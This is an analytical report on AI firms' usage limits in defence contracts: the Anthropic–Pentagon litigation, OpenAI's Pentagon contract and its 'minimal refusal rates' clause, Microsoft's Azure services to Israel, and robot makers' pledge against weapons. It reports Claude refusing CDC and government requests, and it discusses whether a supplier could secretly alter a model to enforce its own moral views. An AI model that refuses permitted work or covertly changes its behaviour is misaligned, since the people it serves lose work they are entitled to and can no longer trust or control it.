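Officials had also acted as though they didn't believe their own assessment. Their threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." In April the White House was discussing joint work on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance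 to respond.

The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, and her ruling did not require it to accept Anthropic's limits or keep using Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. He relied on the facts that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that the argument over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

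One incident in which Claude refused government users looks less serious in Lin's ruling. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. Still, the incident supports Katsas's general point that restrictions built into a model can take effect without anyone at the company making a decision at the time.

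At oral argument in May, Katsas and Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On its own, that reasoning would count against every supplier, since their models are black boxes too. The September opinion relies more on restrictions specific to Anthropic. Rival models also refuse some requests, but Google, for one, has since agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

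The statutes' different wording may explain part of the split. "Any person" plainly includes an American company acting openly, while "an adversary" suggests an enemy. "Manipulate" is also milder than "subvert", although in § 4713 it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", which suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind there as well. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

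The two courts also disagreed about the First Amendment, largely over what had changed before February 2026. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had given it a contract anyway. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January. They acted only when Anthropic refused the clause, so Katsas concluded that the refusal was the reason. Lin concluded that they acted because of the publicity, since the usage limits had been in force for two years without trouble and officials first raised the idea of a supply chain risk after the argument became public.

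Katsas has the better argument on timing, because Anthropic had nothing to refuse until the Pentagon demanded that it remove the limits. But Katsas's argument is weakened by Michael's memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Katsas also reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin reviewed Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which are much harder to explain as a disagreement over one clause.

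Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the First Amendment question. In May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", a remark also reported by Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* attributes the opposite position to her, stating that she thought Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk.

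On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court probably would, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court does, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain, even though Lin found the other designation unlawful.

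### Who would apply the limits

Parnell said that the Pentagon wanted to do neither of the things Anthropic had ruled out, and both sides thought the existing terms allowed the operation that started the dispute. Their definitions differed in borderline cases, as the location-data example shows, but careful drafting might have resolved those differences. Neither side, however, would let the other decide whether a particular use broke the limits. Although the limits were narrow and in writing, Michael treated them as a danger because Anthropic might later interpret them against the Pentagon.

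In practice, the Pentagon already decided whether its own use of Claude complied with the exceptions. It ran Claude on its own systems, and Anthropic could not see the prompts. If Anthropic had suspected a breach, it could have complained, gone to court or declined to supply the next model, but these steps take time and could not have stopped a strike already under way. This is why Lin found the claim that Anthropic had a veto so unconvincing.

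The stronger version of the Pentagon's concern is that a company can train its interpretation of a limit into a model, which then refuses requests during an operation. A treaty or contract clause has no effect until somebody applies it, but a commander whose model refused would have nobody to argue with about Anthropic's interpretation. The evidence did not show that Anthropic had trained either limit into a model. Lin found that the limits at issue were purely contractual, and the Pentagon could test each model before using it. But no customer can test every situation that might arise in a war, and the D.C. Circuit's majority was willing to let the Pentagon act on that doubt.

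Accepting "all lawful uses" might not have removed the Pentagon's doubts. In California, the government argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model to reflect its own moral judgments, whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have protected Anthropic. If she was right, the dispute was no longer just about the two limits, but also about whether the Pentagon could trust a supplier that had views about them.

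The American and Soviet governments trusted each other far less than Anthropic and the Pentagon did, but the ABM Treaty gave them a standing commission where either could routinely raise doubts about the other's conduct. When an Anthropic executive had a question about an operation, the executive asked a software vendor, and Michael cited the question as grounds for calling the company a threat to national security.

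## OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Pentagon

On the evening of 27 February 2026, a few hours after Hegseth acted against Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted the standard Anthropic had refused, letting the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes". It also said it had kept Anthropic's two red lines and added a third.

According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a blog post from early March, OpenAI began negotiating these terms on a Wednesday and signed that Friday. It has never published the full contract. The day after the announcement, it released two paragraphs of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and on 2 March it added two more sentences. Most public argument about the deal concerns those excerpts, but a definition or exception elsewhere in the contract could overturn any interpretation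 of them.

### Red lines in public, conditions in the contract

| What OpenAI ruled out in public | What the contract text of 28 February rules out |
|---|---|
| Directing autonomous weapons systems | "Independently" directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" |
| Mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" |
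| High-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems | Taking over high-stakes decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker" |

The public versions of the commitments have no conditions, but each contract version depends on a rule outside the contract. For example, if no law required a person to approve a citizen's social credit score, the contract would not stop a model from issuing scores without approval.

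The weapons clause has two qualifiers that the public red line lacks, and "independently" is the less important one. A model that sends an officer a ranked list of targets is not directing anything independently. The word is harder to apply when a model steers a drone onto a target while an officer watches and can cancel the strike. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 classes that drone as an autonomous weapon, so the red line forbids it. Under the contract, a Pentagon lawyer could argue that a supervised model is not acting independently.

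The word "requires" matters more because it limits the clause to cases where some rule already demands "human control". Directive 3000.09 instead requires that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise before launch. It is hard to name any rule on conventional weapons that requires human control in the ordinary sense, so the clause, read strictly, covers almost nothing. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, written by a former CIA lawyer, concludes that the weapons paragraph "effectively achieves nothing" because so little law restricts autonomous weapons.

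OpenAI can fairly respond that American tribunals dislike readings that give a clause no effect, so "human control" probably refers loosely to the directive's human judgment. Under that reading, a use that broke the directive would also breach the contract, whereas under a bare "any lawful use" clause it would probably still be lawful and so allowed. But the clause would require only what the Pentagon already requires of itself. A loitering munition that searches for any tank of a certain type and strikes without anyone's approval could pass the directive's reviews. If an OpenAI model chose the tank, the weapon would cross OpenAI's red line but apparently not breach its contract.

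The paragraph's last sentence supports the same reading. It cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, and requires rigorous testing for any use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The parties would hardly have needed to mention testing for autonomous systems if the contract kept OpenAI's models out of them.

OpenAI has continued to describe the contract in terms of its red lines. Nate Evans, a spokesman, told The Intercept in 2026 that the signed agreement reflected them, including "no use" of OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". He did not mention either qualifier. The unpublished text could be stricter than the published paragraph, but that seems unlikely, because a company under attack would have reason to publish its stricter clause.

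### Can a contract hold the law still?

The effect of a clause that depends on "law, regulation, or Department policy" can change when any of these changes, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI addressed this concern in its announcement, saying that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to current standards even if the rules later change.

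If that were right, later changes to the laws and policies the contract cites would not change its meaning. But when someone on X asked which words had this effect, Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, quoted the published paragraph. Asked about "applicable law", she said OpenAI had meant the law in force "at the time the contract is signed". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, pointed to the "date stamps".

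*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) makes a four-part argument that the published wording of OpenAI's contract does not freeze the law.

- American contract law judges whether an act is lawful when someone performs it, not when the parties sign. A railroad gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life in 1871, to settle a claim for injuries. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Mottleys could no longer enforce the deal.
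- The government cannot bargain away its power to make law. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had taken over failing rivals after regulators promised them favourable accounting rules, which Congress then abolished. The banks' contracts required them to comply with all applicable statutes. Howard and Versweyveld read the decision as treating that as a duty to obey new laws as they arrived.
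- Lawyers who want to fix the law at signing write a "freezing clause", which mostly appears in international investment agreements. Nobody would need such clauses if "applicable law" already meant the law on the day of signing, and the published text has none.
- The sentence with the date merely describes the directive and does not make it a term of the contract. If the directive changes, so does the set of lawful purposes.

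The two arguments from Supreme Court cases are weaker than they seem. The Mottleys wanted to keep a benefit that Congress had outlawed, whereas OpenAI worries that the government might relax its rules and then do what the old ones prohibited. Neither case prevents a customer from promising to do less than the law allows. Anthropic's two limits required only that kind of promise, and nobody thought they restricted Congress. In the savings banks' case, the Court held the government liable for breaking its promise, so a contract can make the government pay for a change in the law even though it can't prevent one.

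The arguments about wording are much better. An undated reference to "applicable law" naturally means whatever law applies at the time, and a company that wanted a different meaning could have written it into the contract. Mulligan's account of what OpenAI intended helps only if the Pentagon shared that intention. University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon's Deal With OpenAI* (2026) notes that a State Department official described the contract as permitting "all lawful use". That remark is not about dates, but it gives no sign that the government thought it had accepted a fixed standard.

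The best argument on OpenAI's behalf is that the contract cites a dated edition of the directive. Specific contract terms tend to prevail over general ones, so this citation could outrank the general permission for lawful purposes. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who are otherwise very critical of OpenAI, makes this argument in a footnote. Drafters also have little reason to add a date unless they mean that edition. In international technical standards, a dated reference means the edition cited, and an undated one means the latest. *A Tale of Three Contracts* rejects most of OpenAI's account but accepts that there is a case for reading the directive's wording as fixed.

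The date belongs to the sentence about testing, but the clause about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. By the same convention, that means the latest policy. The years in the surveillance paragraph don't help either, since "1978" is part of the name of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress has amended many times.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told the readers behind the Astral Codex Ten post that without explicit words to the contrary he would strongly favour the reading that follows later changes. Carson co-founded Public First, a political group that lobbies for AI safety rules and is partly funded by Anthropic, so he is not neutral. But OpenAI's claim looks wrong for most of the text even on the argument most favourable to it. The date may have preserved the 2023 testing requirement, but it did not preserve the rule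 about human judgment.

### If the directive changed

President Trump's June 2026 order to update the directive made this a practical question, though the Pentagon had published no new version by early December. The new version could replace the human judgment standard with the looser "controllability" standard in Trump's memorandum and let cheap drones skip some of the tests.

The contract's weapons clause would weaken along with the new policy. OpenAI could argue, perhaps successfully, that the Pentagon still had to carry out the tests required in 2023. It could then insist that a drone be thoroughly tested, but it would have no grounds to object if no person had chosen the drone's target.

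A contract that follows changes in the law can also become stricter. If Congress passed the Senate's draft rule that operators must be able to step in and end an attack, a statute would, for the first time, arguably require "human control" of many conventional weapons. If so, OpenAI's clause would apply to those weapons without renegotiation. On Mulligan's reading, the contract refers only to the law as it stood on the day of signing, so it would not include the new requirement, although the Pentagon would still have to obey the statute.

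### What the amendment of 2 March did

The first complaints were mostly about surveillance. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, recounts in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic, and that a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. She observes that no legal or governance review prompted the change that followed.

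Altman asked to rework the contract with Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. On Monday 2 March Altman announced new wording. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on it but not yet formally signed it. Altman told employees that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

The original surveillance paragraph protected Americans' "private information", a term that arguably excluded anything a data broker would sell, such as records of people's movements, browsing and finances. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out to Fortune (2026) that agencies may lawfully buy such data. The same gap in the law had worried Amodei.

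One of the amendment's two sentences bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws including the Fourth Amendment and FISA. In the other, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through buying or using "commercially acquired" personal information.

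Critics gave it some credit. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, called it a significant improvement on surveillance. Carson thought it went further than current law, if the Pentagon carried it out in good faith, because intelligence agencies are otherwise free to analyse Americans through commercial databases. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, which relies partly on private sources, reports that the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic had failed over the same subject the week before. Bullock was puzzled that the Pentagon would accept terms from OpenAI very close to those it had just punished Anthropic for requesting. But a Pentagon official told Axios that the quarrel with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

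The new wording is stricter than OpenAI's own red line in one respect, because it omits the word "mass". Read plainly, it forbids the Pentagon to use the model to watch a single suspected spy, even with a court's permission. The Pentagon probably did not mean to accept that, which gives its lawyers a strong reason to rely on the opening words, "consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman points out that those words could reinforce the ban or set a condition on it. If they set a condition, surveillance that the Pentagon considers lawful falls outside the ban, and the amendment adds much less than it appears to.

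The other gaps are in single words.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for the Pentagon to collect data on Americans while pursuing another purpose. For example, an analyst might ask the model to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts and receive detailed profiles of three hundred Americans, even though the analyst intended only to study the dealer. Tillipman warns that without a definition covering such foreseeable results, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) recalls a precedent from 2013, when a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly". Documents that Edward Snowden leaked a few months later showed that the NSA did so routinely.

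"Surveillance" has a technical meaning under FISA, roughly the interception of communications. Carson, playing what he called an "evil" general counsel, argued that analysing purchased data would therefore not count as surveillance. This is probably wrong, because the amendment expressly lists the use of commercial data as one way to break the rule. His point about "tracking" and "monitoring" is stronger. Both words suggest something that goes on over time, so a single question, such as who visited a certain mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York, might be neither, and an agency could ask many such questions.

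"U.S. persons and nationals" covers citizens and permanent residents. The former CIA lawyer notes that it leaves out undocumented immigrants and foreigners who are in the country temporarily, and thinks the odd phrase almost certainly reflects a wish to monitor undocumented immigrants. The motive is a guess, but the wording excludes both groups regardless.

Carson also disliked "the Department understands", which he thought weaker than a plain statement that the limitation prohibits these things. The critics may be too suspicious here, because a written record of how one side reads a clause makes it awkward for that side to disown the reading later. The agreed statements that accompanied the ABM Treaty served much the same purpose. However, the reading recorded in the contract still includes the word "deliberate".

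### The intelligence agencies

OpenAI also said that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service. Supplying them would require a new agreement, according to OpenAI, or "a follow-on modification" of the existing one, according to Altman. Neither of the two published sentences contains the promise about intelligence agencies.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work on national security at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that a real exclusion would be in the contract, not in a tweet. Carson said he did not believe the provision existed, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Mulligan told an X user, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with ..." and added that she would want to work with the NSA under the right safeguards.

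If the exclusion exists, it is unclear which agencies it covers. The NSA is one of nine intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, and the Army's intelligence branch is another. The former CIA lawyer suggested that a shrewd official would have Army Intelligence run any surveillance system, because the courts review its procedures less. Whether the Army branch is an agency "like the NSA" depends on wording that outsiders have not seen.

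Requiring a new agreement still prevents an officer's request or a broad reading of the word "Department" from extending the service to the NSA, and it means someone at OpenAI has to make a decision. But the same two parties would negotiate the new agreement, and they could do so in secret.

The amendment did not change the weapons paragraph. Bullock pointed this out and added that OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Howard reported the informal opinion of his law firm's chief executive that every earlier concern about autonomous weapons still applied. For weapons, OpenAI was relying mainly on something other than the contract's wording.

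### A block instead of a promise

OpenAI's main defence is that the way it delivers its models protects its red lines better than any contract clause. The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates its own "safety stack", the layers of software and training that screen requests and make a model refuse some of them. OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the government. The company said other laboratories had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies.

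This argument is serious because a company can sue or terminate the contract only after it finds a breach, and by then the strike or search has happened. Under ordinary federal contracts, the supplier must usually keep working during the dispute, and the remedy is usually money. Tillipman, who is sceptical of nearly everything else in the deal, thinks the safety stack may be its most meaningful protection because it can act while the model is being used. The argument looked stronger after Judge Lin found in August that Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block a use that broke its limits.

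The claim about the cloud is weaker. OpenAI says that a fully autonomous weapon would need "edge deployment", which means running the model on the weapon itself. The Astral Codex Ten post replies that a model in a data centre can steer a weapon over a radio link, as human pilots already steer drones. A loitering munition could send its video to the cloud, where a model could pick a tank and send back the order to dive. The cloud-only rule does exclude a munition that carries the model on board and keeps searching for targets after it loses the link. This matters because enemies jam links, but Anthropic reportedly thought the rule made no difference because such models would run in the cloud anyway.

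Tillipman asks which provision controls if the safety stack blocks a use that the contract permits as lawful. She reads Hegseth's January order, which called for models free of suppliers' usage limits, as aimed at technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

Altman gave staff two accounts of how much control OpenAI would have over the Pentagon's use of its models. On the day of the deal, he said the government would let OpenAI build its own safety stack and would not force the model to perform a task it had refused, according to *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*. A few days later, in remarks that Tillipman quotes, he told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government willing to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one competitor,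 probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. The later account replaces a right to refuse with bargaining power. That power lasts only while OpenAI's models are better than the alternatives, and by May the Pentagon had eight suppliers.

The published text contains no clause giving OpenAI control of the stack, so outsiders can't tell which account is correct. The answer determines whether the software's design can provide more protection than the contract's wording. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, both sides in the Anthropic talks believed that under an "all lawful use" clause, a supplier could not deliberately build in refusals of lawful requests unless the contract allowed it. If they were right, OpenAI's software is allowed to block only the uses that OpenAI's contract forbids.

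After 2 March, that would be enough to justify a filter against bulk analysis of Americans' purchased data, because a clause now covers such analysis. No such clause would support a filter that stopped a model from choosing tanks as targets for an approved munition. The design therefore has the weakest legal support on autonomous weapons, where OpenAI depends on it most.

The presidential memorandum of June directs agencies to keep suppliers from materially changing their AI systems without approval. OpenAI had said it would be "running and updating classifiers", the programs that sort acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. Under the memorandum, an update that made the system refuse more requests would arguably need the Pentagon's approval.

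The cleared staff are a weaker safeguard than the announcement implied. Under a contract document dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained under freedom of information law, they help government employees set up and use the system, and the Pentagon can send them to "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. They might well notice a forbidden use there, but their job is to make the system work for the commanders they support.

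The same document has a section headed "System Oversight", which might contain every right that OpenAI claims, but the government blacked out the entire section. The Google and xAI records that The Intercept received have no such section, but those records did not yet include the two companies' agreements for classified networks, so the comparison shows little.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

A safety stack works partly by refusing requests, so the contract's terms on refusals matter. A document that appeared in September 2026 seemed to show what those terms were.

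The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on records that the outlet had obtained through a lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. One record was P00003, an updated version of the prototype contract that OpenAI had signed in 2025. Among other work, it required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to P00003 that day, three weeks before the deal for classified networks.

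OpenAI denied this. Evans said that the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". Evans also said that the document looked like an early Pentagon draft and that the Pentagon had removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it.

The government's account changed several times. The Intercept had asked for only final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" and promised a full explanation, but stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not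 the final version and that the correct one would follow, without giving a date. Finally, a Pentagon spokesman said the phrase did not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI.

The word "active" would allow for the phrase having appeared in an earlier version that was later replaced. OpenAI's statement denies even that, and a company that knew a signed copy might emerge in court would be reckless to make such a statement falsely. The evidence on the other side is the signature of 6 February and a government lawyer's confirmation in an ongoing lawsuit. The draft explanation is more likely, since agencies do release the wrong file, but only the signed text would prove it. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon wanted the phrase. The Intercept is separately suing OpenAI over copyright, which it discloses in the article.

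It is also unclear what the phrase would have required. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once worked at OpenAI and had criticised its 2024 policy change, took it to mean "little or no safeguards". But a buyer could reasonably ask for fewer mistaken refusals, because ordinary chatbots turn down plenty of harmless military work, such as summarising a report on roadside bombs. "Minimal" could mean as few refusals as the red lines allow, or as few as engineers can achieve. Under the second reading, a model that declined to help with a forbidden use would have breached the contract's requirements, and OpenAI's main safeguard would have counted as a defect.

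The 27 February version, which covers classified networks, keeps the heading on testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government has blacked out the text beneath it.

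## Promises about what customers do: Microsoft in Israel and the robot makers

OpenAI negotiated its limits with the Pentagon, but Microsoft sold cloud and AI services to the Israeli Ministry of Defence under its standard terms, which bind any business that rents its servers. Customers promise not to do certain things, and Microsoft decides how to respond if they break that promise. In 2022 six robot makers pledged not to arm their machines or help anyone else do so, a promise that also depended on their customers.

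### What the ministry agreed to

Microsoft sets its limits in two documents. The first is the acceptable use policy in *For Online Services*, the general terms for its cloud products. It forbids customers from using a service unlawfully or "to violate the rights of others", and it does not mention weapons, war or surveillance. The only clause that mentions death restricts uses in which a failure of the service could kill someone, so it does not address a targeting system killing the people its operators meant to kill.

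The second document is Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services. The April 2025 version bans use "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". It also bans unlawful surveillance and, in a separate item, ongoing surveillance of a person without their "valid consent". It does not use the phrase "mass surveillance". Because the code covers only AI services, it would apply to a tool that transcribes phone calls but not to the storage that holds the recordings.

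Read literally, the code would stop almost any army from using Microsoft's AI in its main work, because armies exist to be able to inflict harm and nobody consents to being watched by an intelligence service. Microsoft can't have read it that way, since it was selling AI to a defence ministry at war. In practice, the meaning of the terms depended on how Microsoft chose to apply them. Microsoft may, at its "sole discretion", cut off a customer it judges to be in breach. It can also change the code during a subscription, because customers must follow the latest version, whereas the general terms stay fixed until the subscription ends.

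### "No evidence" in May 2025

By spring 2025 Microsoft employees were publicly protesting the company's work for the Israeli military. On 15 May Microsoft (2025) published the results of an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm. Microsoft said it had interviewed dozens of employees and found "no evidence to date" that Azure, its cloud platform, or its AI had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. It also said it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It confirmed that it supplied the ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation.

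Microsoft described its terms as banning use that "inflicts harm", but the code bans use that "can inflict harm". A reviewer applying the code has to find only a risk of harm, while a reviewer applying the paraphrase has to find an injured person and trace the injury to Azure, which Microsoft had little chance of doing from its offices.

Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or the ministry's work on other companies' clouds, presumably including work under the Nimbus contract that Google and Amazon hold. It did not mention that it does not open customers' files in investigations of this kind, a limit that turned out to matter more.

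### Millions of phone calls

The next allegation concerned Microsoft's own servers, so neither of the blind spots the company had admitted would explain missing the activity. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The Guardian investigated jointly with the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call.

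+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked company documents. Unit 8200 had previously kept the calls of tens of thousands of people it regarded as suspects. Azure let it keep the calls of millions, and Israeli sources described an ambition to store "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to roughly 200 million hours of audio. The documents did not show how much of that data belonged to Unit 8200.

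Three intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several others said the project had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks.

How much Microsoft knew is in dispute. A spokesperson said that the company had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity. The leaked documents describe daily contact between the unit and Microsoft's engineers, who were building a separate area for it within Azure. One intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of room for audio files, and could have guessed the rest. After publication, the army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found the following month.

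### The same terms, applied differently

On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run a new review, and announced that its standard terms "prohibit this type of usage". Neither document names mass surveillance, so Microsoft was interpreting its terms, probably the ban on violating other people's rights. The interpretation is a good one, because recording a whole population's calls violates privacy under most definitions.

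On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, said the evidence supported "elements of" The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The reviewers had used only Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose outside sources had information that Microsoft could not access without breaking its privacy promises to the customer.

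Microsoft did this without changing its clauses on unlawful use and on the rights of others, which are identical in the versions stored in February 2025 and August 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) records that the company updated the acceptable use policy "for clarity" in June 2026, but the new items cover topics such as data scraping and reverse engineering, and the current policy still does not mention surveillance.

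The unit's conduct was not new either, since The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) dates the reported storage to 2022. The change by September was partly that Microsoft knew more. It is hard to find "harm" in a large customer's records without knowing where to look, and a reviewer who had read about the audio on Dutch servers would know which bills to check. But the records were Microsoft's own, and most of them must have existed in May. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) argued that years of reporting had given the company ample reason to look harder at its Israeli business. By August the company also faced employee protests and a letter from 60 investors. Outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from new knowledge and how much from a new willingness to act on it.

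Microsoft also changed how it described its terms. In May 2025 it stressed the ban on harm. The *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the final account of the review, describes the same two documents as banning uses that facilitate "the mass surveillance of civilian populations", and leaves out harm. This reading made the terms easier to enforce, because Microsoft could act on the storage of the recordings without deciding whether they had helped anyone choose targets. The summary neither repeats nor withdraws the May statement that Microsoft had found no evidence of anyone using Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza.

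### What the cut-off achieved

Unit 8200 lost Microsoft as a host but apparently kept the recordings. The Guardian later reported that the data seemed to have left the Netherlands and that the unit planned to move it to Amazon. According to The Decoder, Amazon and Google had agreed under Nimbus to build data centres inside Israel, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators.

Most of Microsoft's other business with the ministry continued, including its Windows and Office licences. EFF, an American digital rights group, complained in May 2026 that the company had never explained exactly which services it had suspended. That month the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left the company, and Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* attributes his departure directly to the review. According to The Decoder's summary, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that headquarters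 had looked into whether the Israeli branch had been open about what the ministry was doing.

In June 2026, Microsoft promised to strengthen checks before it signs national security contracts, review its policies when circumstances change, and let employees raise concerns anonymously, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). It also promised to look at how it oversees security clearances in some countries. That could matter a great deal, because an employee with a clearance may know what a customer is doing but be legally unable to tell head office.

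European privacy regulators may still reach their own conclusions about the facts. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reports that activists complained to the Irish regulator in December 2025, citing Microsoft employees who alleged that the company had helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres. On 7 December 2026 two groups filed another complaint in the Netherlands. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) cites a Politico report that leaked documents linked data at a Dutch site to an Israeli government app that Palestinians use.

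### Six robot makers

In October 2021 the American company Ghost Robotics showed a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back at an army trade fair. A year later six other companies published an open letter against arming such machines. They were Boston Dynamics (which makes the robot dog Spot), Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree (a Chinese maker of much cheaper robot dogs).

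The signatories pledged not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots", or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to "support others to do so". They also promised to review, "when possible", how customers intended to use the robots, and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk of weaponisation. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and policing.

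The word "general-purpose" limits the pledge to the kind of product that Google's 2018 list allowed. A signatory could therefore design a gun platform from scratch for an army and argue that it was never a general-purpose robot. The robot makers' stated reason was that robots on sale to the public can go where people live and work. This reason explains the limit but leaves unclear whether the pledge covers a military version of an ordinary model.

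"Support" might mean only practical help with fitting the weapon, such as designing a bracket or writing the aiming software, or it might also cover selling batteries and spare legs to a customer the company knows is arming its robots. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses broader wording than the robot makers did, forbidding its members to assist anyone "in any way" with activities it bans. "Weaponising" also does not seem to cover scouting. The French army took Spot on a training exercise in 2021, and an unarmed robot that finds the enemy for soldiers to shoot would not break the pledge.

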